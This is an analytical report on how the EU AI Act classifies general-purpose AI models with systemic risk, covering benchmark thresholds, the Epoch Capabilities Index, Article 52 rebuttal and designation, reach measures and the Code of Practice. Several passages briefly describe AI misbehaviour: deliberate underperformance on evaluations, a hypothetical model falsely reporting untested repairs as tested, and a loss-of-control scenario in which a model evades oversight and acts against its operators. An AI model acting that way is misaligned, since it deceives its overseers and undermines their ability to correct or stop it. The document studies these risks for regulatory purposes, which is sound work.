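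On the study's data, the first step would exclude 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step doesn't make clear whether a model must fail both tests to be excluded or only one. This affects Llama 3.1 405B, which scored too low on GPQA Diamond (35.9%) but just high enough on MATH level 5 (45.2%). If one failure is sufficient, the second step excludes it. Otherwise, the third step excludes it because its overall score is below GPT-4o's. The result is the same here, but a regulator would need to settle the rule before using it.

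Every model that matches or exceeds GPT-4o's overall score would pass the screening. This is encouraging, but the cut-offs would need rechecking whenever the benchmarks or the reference model changed.

### Robustness tests and broken runs

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 when the order is identical and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

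| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| The same with 5 points | 0.91 |
| The same with 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Ten models removed, average of 100 random draws | 0.99 |
| Thirty models removed, average of 100 random draws | 0.81 |

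They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical use, but describe the tests as preliminary. The overall ranking does seem stable. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that only about 23 pairs changed order.

A regulator cares more about the models near the threshold, and their position is much less certain. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it above. Independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark gives the overall score a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than twice the gap between these two models. Noise is much less likely to reverse the order of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose scores are 1.30 apart.

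The first component explained 69% of the variation between models, less than in the study by Ruan and colleagues. The second explained 18% and the third 6%. A regulator that relies on the first component alone therefore ignores nearly a third of the variation.

The most serious fault is in the data for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and it scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table. The three-step procedure would have excluded it immediately because of its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so a failed test would have counted as evidence of low capability.

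Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this case and warn that there may be others. Some rows look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 73% on MATH level 5, far more than GPT-4o, but only 8% on MMLU-Pro. QwQ-32B-Preview is listed with 81% on HumanEval and less than 3% on everything else. Hobbhahn and colleagues also estimated a few missing results, and the table doesn't mark which ones.

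Removing models at random doesn't address this problem, because it tests whether the weights depend on which models are included and doesn't change any model's results. The faulty results also enter the averages and weights used to calculate every other model's score. The authors present the example as a proof of concept and say a real implementation would have to be far more rigorous. That seems right, and the regulator should at least check the transcripts of any run with a surprisingly low score.

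### When a provider wants a low score

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but some may prefer low ones if a high score brings extra legal duties. A provider could make the model worse, either in general or on the benchmark that would reduce its overall score the most. It could also leave the model unchanged but test it badly, for example with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this "strategic underelicitation".

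They propose several remedies:

- The regulator specifies exactly how to run each benchmark, including the prompts and the number of runs.
- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods that the provider claims to have used, the regulator's results prevail.

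They also expect reputation to deter cheating, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This works best for benchmarks that customers follow, because a provider loses little by doing badly on an old test that its competitors no longer advertise. Precise instructions help with question-and-answer tests, but the authors accept that agentic tests are easier to manipulate. The third remedy is probably the strongest, although it requires the regulator to have access to the model and run its own tests.

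The three-step screening makes underperformance easier. DeepSeek-V3 would have to lose about 26 percentage points on GPQA Diamond alone to fall below GPT-4o's overall score. But losing 12 points on MMLU-Pro would end its assessment at the first step, even though its overall score would still be about 1.5. One way to reduce the temptation to underperform would be to run all the benchmarks on a random sample of the models that fail early, and on any model whose provider advertises much better results elsewhere.

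### How the basket has aged

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds, list of models and test instructions every six months. Their example used data from February 2025, so it was already due for an update when it was published eight months later.

Models were already scoring close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval, and the authors thought that HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025. GPQA Diamond still looked difficult, with a best score of 72% in their table, but by the end of 2025 leading developers were reporting more than 90% on it.

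The formula cannot separate today's leading models well. A model with 95% on every benchmark would score 4.39, only about half a point below the maximum. The leading models would all have to score within roughly that half point, which is less than the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

GPQA Diamond also shows a weakness in the definition of saturation. A score in the low nineties is not within one point of 100%, so the benchmark would not count as saturated. But the authors suspect that some questions are unanswerable or have wrong answers in the key, in which case no model can get near 100% by answering correctly. They would let the regulator lower the ceiling for such a benchmark, and it would probably have to do so for GPQA Diamond.

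The coding benchmarks have had worse problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected working solutions because they required a particular function name or checked for features the task had not mentioned.

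OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A 50-problem subset of the kind Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would draw on the same problems.

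OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing some broken ones, amounting to at least about a tenth of all the tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass, so errors in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them.

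Other benchmarks have problems too. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on four new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI, which rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch had too little information to reach a verdict on four further benchmarks.

Updating every six months is therefore a minimum, and it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to check the new benchmarks and run them on enough models to recalculate the weights. Scores from different editions would also not be comparable, because the averages and scale factors would have changed. A provider whose model scored 1.2 in spring could not tell from that score whether the model would pass in autumn.

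### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses part of this problem by estimating the difficulty of benchmarks together with the capability of models. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the basic formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability approaches and passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with ECIs near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML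 remains informative over a wider range.

Models need not all take the same tests. Results from models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark saturates. The first version of the method, by Ho and colleagues, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks at 41. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

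The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum, and gives a range of uncertainty for every other model. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch changed its statistical model partly to make these ranges better justified. The ranges can be wide, as with GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 161.3 with a 90% interval from 158.4 to 170.3. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this interval covers around ten months of progress. A regulator would have to decide whether a model is in the class when its estimate is above the threshold, or only when the whole interval is.

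| | JRC proposal | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Every model on the same benchmarks, with a few gaps filled by estimates | At least four suitable scores per model, from overlapping benchmarks |
| Replacing a benchmark | New weights and a new scale | The existing scale continues, though values may shift |
| Highest possible score | 4.90 in the example | None |
| Uncertainty | Separate robustness tests | An interval for each model |
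| Ease of checking | A provider can enter four results in a formula | Requires the full dataset and statistical software, though the code is public |

Saturation still affects the index. Its statistical model cannot handle perfect scores, so Epoch treats 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The formula suggests why, since on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99% puts a model about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it about 33 points above.

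A model's value can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch estimates everything jointly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart reported 166. The two-point change is small on this scale, but it equals GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison. If the Commission used such an index, it would need to fix the values for a set period, so that a provider's duties didn't change when someone tested a competitor's model.

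Both methods reduce capability to one number. Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not really one-dimensional but defend the assumption as a useful simplification. Their index predicted results well on most benchmarks that had enough data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Lee's figures for newer models also vary by domain. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Whether a model "matches" the most advanced ones can therefore depend on the domain. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

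Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, and developers can optimise their models for the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, though Epoch has full rights over the index. A regulator could reasonably use the method, but it should collect its own data before basing legal duties on the results.

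OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a different common measure. It measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and OpenAI would apply it to models after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* welcomes the proposal but objects that it misses everything developers do after pre-training, and that companies' models are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and is far more capable. Perplexity might complement benchmarks, but it would be a poor replacement for them under Article 51.

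### When the frontier moves on

Under the JRC proposal, the threshold rises as models improve. At each update, the regulator would set the threshold between the weakest model it still counts among the most advanced and the strongest model it doesn't. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will then no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues describe this as the "moving target problem".

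A model could quickly stop counting as one of the most advanced. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a separate index. If the regulator defined the most advanced models as those within 14 points of the record, or about a year's progress, the threshold would now be 160. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would be well below it at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, would be barely above it and would drop out once the record rose by another one or two points.

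A model can remain dangerous after more advanced models overtake it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model performs as well on cybersecurity benchmarks as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

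One argument for releasing older models from the extra duties is that defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses an older one could exploit. The duties would otherwise cover a growing number of models that add little to the overall risk. This argument depends on defenders making the repairs. Power grids and hospital networks often run old software for years, so an older model may remain dangerous to them long after browser developers have fixed their products.

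The definition in Article 3(64) doesn't specify when to compare a model with the most advanced ones. If the regulator compares them only at release, a model stays in the systemic-risk class even after others overtake it. If it repeats the comparison every six months, as the JRC proposal implies, a model can drop out while people are still using it. This would also treat models unevenly, because Llama 3.1 405B would remain subject to the compute presumption, while a more efficient model that qualified only through its benchmark scores could leave. It would be better to use this comparison to decide which models enter the class, and to remove a model only after checking whether its dangerous capabilities still matter.

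## Rebutting the presumption, and designation below the threshold

A provider that has notified the Commission can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to that class even if its training compute is below the threshold. Article 52 sets out both procedures, and Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended no article between 50 and 56, so Article 52 is unchanged.

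### What a provider can argue

The provider may send its arguments with the notification. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts two lines of argument. The first is that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, despite the presumption based on compute. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot present such risks. The second is that the model presents no systemic risks even though it is among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this second argument, so most providers will have to argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities.

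*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that the provider bears the burden of proof. The provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so the provider will probably lose if the evidence leaves real doubt about whether its model matches the leading ones.

The European Commission expects the provider to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If the provider notifies before training ends, it can submit forecasts instead, for instance by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

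- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data, and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, the expected context length and the tools the model will probably use

A provider can use these details to explain why a model is weaker than expected for its compute. It might show, for example, that it used much of the compute to train on a narrow set of data.

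The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider that notifies at the start of a 70-day training run therefore compares a forecast of its own model with models that already exist. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model is at 5 × 10^25.

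Llama 3.1 405B shows how hard it is to predict whether a rebuttal would succeed. Its compute would count against Meta, while its benchmark scores would help Meta's case if the reference model were GPT-4o but not if it were Claude 3 Opus. The Commission has not named a reference model, so a provider in this position could not know in advance how strong its evidence was. A new model with the same compute and scores would have a much better case today because the leading models have improved.

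### While the Commission decides

The provider must comply with the extra duties while it waits for the European Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends a draft decision so that the provider can respond. The provider can also see its file, subject to the protection of confidential information and business secrets. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

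Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' account of this procedure sets a deadline for the decision, so a provider could spend months meeting duties that the Commission later lifts.

| Commission decision | Effect on the extra duties |
|---|---|
| Rejects the provider's arguments | They have applied since the model met the capability condition |
| Accepts the provider's arguments | They end when the provider learns of the decision |
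| Designates a model that the provider should have notified | They have applied since the model met the capability condition |
| Designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria | They begin when the provider learns of the decision |

Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, a provider might succeed because its model is poor at coding, then train the model further on code until it is among the best. The provider would have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

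### Designation, alerts and reassessment

Under one of the two forms of designation, set out in Article 52(1) and reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 52 Procedure*, the Commission can designate a model that presents systemic risks and that the provider failed to notify the Commission about.

The other form of designation, under Article 52(4), applies the Annex XIII criteria regardless of the model's training compute. A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt it. Under Article 90, the panel can send this alert to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission still decides whether to designate the model.

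The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Alerts could be most useful for efficient open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, which experts can test without the provider's help. The panel may have much less evidence about closed models. The Commission has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. These could help it find models that providers have not notified it about.

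A provider whose model has been designated under Article 52(4) can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again, according to the copy of Article 52(5) published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. For example, a provider whose model was designated on 1 March 2027 could first ask on 1 September 2027. If the Commission maintained the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028.

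The release of much stronger models could be a new reason to reassess a model the Commission designated for its capabilities, and a large fall in users could be one for a model designated for its reach. However, the guidelines describe this procedure only for models designated under Article 52(4), with no equivalent for a provider whose rebuttal failed, even though its model will also fall behind the frontier.

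### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission makes an overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. There is no formula for combining them, and a model need not score highly on all seven to be designated.

Criteria (a) to (c) concern the resources behind the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also judge from indicators such as cost, training time or energy use. These overlap heavily, and a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will often look modest on all three. Data quality is the most useful addition to compute, because assessing it can account for distillation from a stronger model.

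Criterion (d) covers a model's types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type. The Commission can therefore compare an image model with other image models, and not only with the strongest language models.

Criterion (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. Besides comparing scores, the Commission can consider how many tasks the model performs without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works, how well it scales and what tools it can use.

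Autonomy and tools matter because they determine how much a model can do without a person. If a model can only suggest a correction to a power grid's software, an engineer still has to check and install it, whereas a model that can open the files, change the code and run it may complete the whole task. An operator can also run many copies of it at once. But tools usually belong to the product built around a model, so the same model may be able to do very different things in different products. The Commission would have to decide which products to consider.

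Criteria (f) and (g) concern reach, measured by the number of business users and registered end-users. None of the seven criteria directly measures how much harm a model could do. A model could therefore meet several of them without being especially dangerous, although the Commission would probably consider danger when choosing its candidates.

### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Under criterion (f), the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption has a weaker effect than the compute presumption. A model above 10^25 FLOP is classified as having systemic risk without a Commission decision, but one with 10,000 business users is not classified that way until the Commission designates it. The number of users is only one of the criteria the Commission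 must consider.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, only the compute thresholds for new and modified models currently create a duty to notify. The Commission might therefore not know that a model has reached 10,000 business users unless it asks.

It is unclear which business customers to count. A cloud platform may offer dozens of models to all of them. If the Commission counted every customer with access, all the models on a platform with 10,000 business customers in the Union would reach the user threshold, including those that hardly anyone uses. Counting only active users would measure impact better, but the Annex refers to users to whom the model has been "made available".

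### Measuring how many people use a model

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise measure. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document. Someone who only reads an AI-written article doesn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

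Each month, companies that make a model available would report how many users in the Union sent it more than a set number of requests. They would count registered users of websites and apps, and users of application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to the model. For services without registration, they would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

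API counts alone can be far too low. Suppose a legal software company uses one API account to provide case summaries to 40,000 lawyers. The API host counts one user, while the software company counts 40,000. Röttger and colleagues would collect both reports and add them, for a total of 40,001. They accept that this would double-count people who use the same model through several services, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

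They reject public figures such as downloads, online searches and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and the regulator would have to repeat the surveys very often.

There would be separate thresholds for reporting and classification. A company would have to report only if its services had perhaps thousands of users, which the researchers expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's total reach would matter for classification only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. Because there is little public information about use in the Union, the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

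One remaining problem is that the study uses "provider" more broadly than the Act does. The study includes anyone who makes a model available, even a cloud company hosting someone else's model. Under the Act, the provider is generally the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Another is that the researchers leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports from hosts. Without those reports, the count would miss much of the use of open-weight models.

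The study also proposes counting users of each specific model, such as a dated version of GPT-4o, but the European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. Counting each version separately could keep a very popular model below the threshold if its users were divided among several versions. Combining the versions and removing duplicate users where possible would fit the Commission's approach better.

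### Risks that come from wide use

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot influences what its users learn and how they understand an issue. The effect of one answer may be tiny, but similar answers to millions of people could influence society. They give four examples:

- a political slant that affects public debate and voters' choices
- gender or racial stereotypes in ordinary writing tasks
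- a preference for one culture, such as that of the United States, which makes societies more alike and serves some groups less well
- false or misleading information, for instance about climate change

These risks can arise without a frontier model or a user with bad intentions. The researchers expect less severe harm than from dangerous frontier capabilities, but consider it almost certain that these risks are already causing harm. Their examples make this plausible but do not measure how much any model has changed public opinion.

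Inaccurate legal summaries fit this account well. A mid-ranking model that invents an earlier ruling in one summary in a thousand may do little damage in one office, but it could put false rulings into many cases if tens of thousands of lawyers use it. Code for critical systems is different, because a few engineers may use a model to write software that millions of people depend on. The study excludes such critical uses from its definition of reach, so a count of users would not reflect them.

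Their approach also faces a legal difficulty, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, while Röttger and colleagues describe risks that weaker models share. Recital 111 and Annex XIII support the approach better, since both treat reach as a possible basis for classification. Still, a provider designated only for its number of users would have a serious argument for challenging the designation before the Court of Justice.

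The main practical objection is that a test based only on reach would place duties on many more providers and distract the AI Office from the most dangerous capabilities. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that rules about bias may be politically controversial and that the AI Office would need expertise in social effects as well as security. They do not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

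The objection is stronger against a threshold of 10,000 business users than against one of millions of people. Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to account for most use, and many of those are probably above the compute threshold already. A high threshold might therefore add few models to the class. Monthly reporting would still burden hundreds of companies, so the AI Office would be sensible to start by asking the largest hosts for figures.

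### Testing the criteria on ESM3

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins and predicting their properties. It works with protein sequences, structures and functions rather than human language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that its provider should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone could use it to help develop a biological weapon. They conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, and suggest designation as the easiest short-term remedy.

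They first have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because the Commission can designate only such models. Other software can clearly incorporate it. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from the rest). The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 also performs several different protein tasks, but the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one field is enough.

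Qureshi and colleagues base the designation on Article 51(1)(b), which has no compute threshold. They point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and that Recital 110 includes biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development. They also describe ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

ESM3 may be too specialised to be general-purpose. It appears to fail the European Commission's indicative test, because it generates neither human language nor images or video from text. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models that can only perform a narrow set of tasks, such as predicting the weather or modelling physical systems. ESM3's tasks differ from one another, but they all concern proteins. The Act's reference to biological sequences doesn't settle whether ESM3 is general-purpose, because a general language model can also process them.

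The guidelines offer a narrow way around this, although Qureshi and colleagues find no clear one. The Commission accepts that, in exceptional cases, a model that fails the indicative test may still be general-purpose if it meets the Act's definition. It could apply that exception to ESM3 without revising the guidelines, but it would have to explain why protein tasks are varied enough to meet that definition.

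The compute figure in the paper also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 771 billion training tokens. But the usual approximation gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have had to process the whole dataset about 165 times to reach the published figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need only about 2.4 passes, so the figure very probably belongs to it. The small model, which is the paper's main focus and which anyone can download, seems to be well below even the 10^23 FLOP in the indicative test for general-purpose models.

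On the first five criteria, ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3 are very different candidates:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 | ESM3, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | 98 billion |
| (b) Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | 771 billion tokens |
| (c) Training compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text | Protein sequences, structures and functions |
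| (e) Capabilities | Higher combined score than GPT-4o on four benchmarks | Frontier model for protein design, according to Qureshi and colleagues |

DeepSeek-V3 was clearly general-purpose and close to the leading models when it appeared, whereas the case for designating ESM3 depends almost entirely on its specialised inputs and abilities. Qureshi and colleagues treat ESM3's possible usefulness to an attacker as a high-impact capability, but Article 3(64) defines that term by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, not by danger. Criterion (d) partly supports their view, because it allows the Commission to consider the state of the art for a particular type of model.

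The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues relied on their own judgement about which stages of an attack ESM3 might make easier, which they acknowledge is subjective and untested. They cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools significantly increase the real-world risk.

Designating ESM3 under the present text would therefore be possible but easy to challenge. The paper also proposes revising the guidelines, amending the Act so that the Commission can designate specialised models directly, and using export controls or biosecurity law. Revising the guidelines would be quick but could not change the Act's definition. An amendment would take longer, but it would be much more legally secure and would cover other biological models with the same problem.

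### No public record of decisions

News coverage up to December 2026 contains no report of a designation, a decision on a rebuttal or an official list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission may have made decisions without announcing them. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep the list up to date while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information included questions about safety, security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office uses these requests to check compliance with existing duties, and they do not designate anyone.

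Without a list, companies that modify someone else's model may be unable to tell whether it is classified as carrying systemic risk. If they also don't know its training compute, they can't tell which of the two substitute thresholds for modifiers applies to them, and the two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. They can ask the original provider or consult unofficial estimates such as Epoch AI's, but those estimates cannot show whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or designated a model below the threshold.

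## Which capabilities can give rise to systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to work out how their models could cause large-scale harm, but doesn't list the capabilities to examine. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which applies only to these models, includes such a list. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

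### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The chapter separates what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities) and what its surroundings allow it to do (its affordances, such as access to tools). It lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Capabilities in the Code |
|---|---|
| Direct means of harm | Offensive cyber skills; skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and similar weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception |
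| Independent work | Operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it |
| Escaping or changing its limits | Evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research |
| Ways of acting | Processing several types of input and output; using tools and computers; controlling physical systems |

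Only the first group leads fairly directly to harm. The others make a model more powerful in general, and many ordinary products depend on them. Most leading models can use tools and read images, so a provider learns little about risk from finding these capabilities until it considers what someone could do with them. The Code describes the list as non-exhaustive.

The ten propensities include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact). The affordances and other sources include the level of human oversight, the number of users, how easily someone can remove the model's guardrails, and whether the model helps attackers more than defenders.

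A provider needs different tests for capabilities, propensities and affordances. Suppose a model maintains software for a power grid. Its ability to rewrite the control program is a capability, which the provider can measure with difficult tasks. If it sometimes reports untested repairs as tested, that is a propensity, which the provider may need hundreds of runs to notice. Permission to install repairs without an engineer's approval is an affordance, which the grid operator can withdraw without changing the model.

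### The four risks every signatory must assess

Signatories compile their own list of risks that the model might pose, and decide which of them are systemic. They must also assess four risks that the Code specifies:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, where a model enables attacks or accidents
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
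- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- Harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

The Code's descriptions of CBRN harm and cyber offence mention both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact. A provider therefore has to consider both novices who could not have attempted an attack before and experts who can now do more damage. Testing how much a model helps one group may provide very little evidence about how much it helps the other.

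For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or a probability distribution.

### From skill to harm

A provider needs more than a test score to judge whether a model is dangerous. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the path to harm to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specific harm becomes feasible for a specific actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access the actor can use to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and a model may add others. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, and a higher gate doesn't necessarily mean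 a worse harm.

On this account, a capability is dangerous if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluator should first name the outcome, the actor and the obstacle that the model removes. The next step is to measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and to record which obstacles remain and whether the same capability also helps defenders. The table applies this to one illustrative scenario for each of the four risks:

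| Risk | Actor | Outcome | Obstacle the model may remove | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A criminal group with a foothold in a power company's network | Control of the company's systems | Lack of skilled attackers | Security staff who notice and respond |
| CBRN harm | A person with no laboratory experience | A dangerous pathogen | Lack of expert knowledge | Materials, equipment and manual skill |
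| Harmful manipulation | A foreign state | A shift in opinion before a vote | The cost of skilled persuaders | Reaching voters and keeping their attention |
| Loss of control | The model itself | It keeps acting against its operators' instructions | Its need for human help | Containment, monitoring and shutdown |

The comparison helps evaluators avoid treating "biology" or "cyber" as one level of danger. The rungs can mislead, though, because not every bit of help brings an actor closer. Someone without fissile material cannot build a nuclear weapon however much a model explains. The number of rungs in each case is also a judgement, and CSIS offers no way to measure it.

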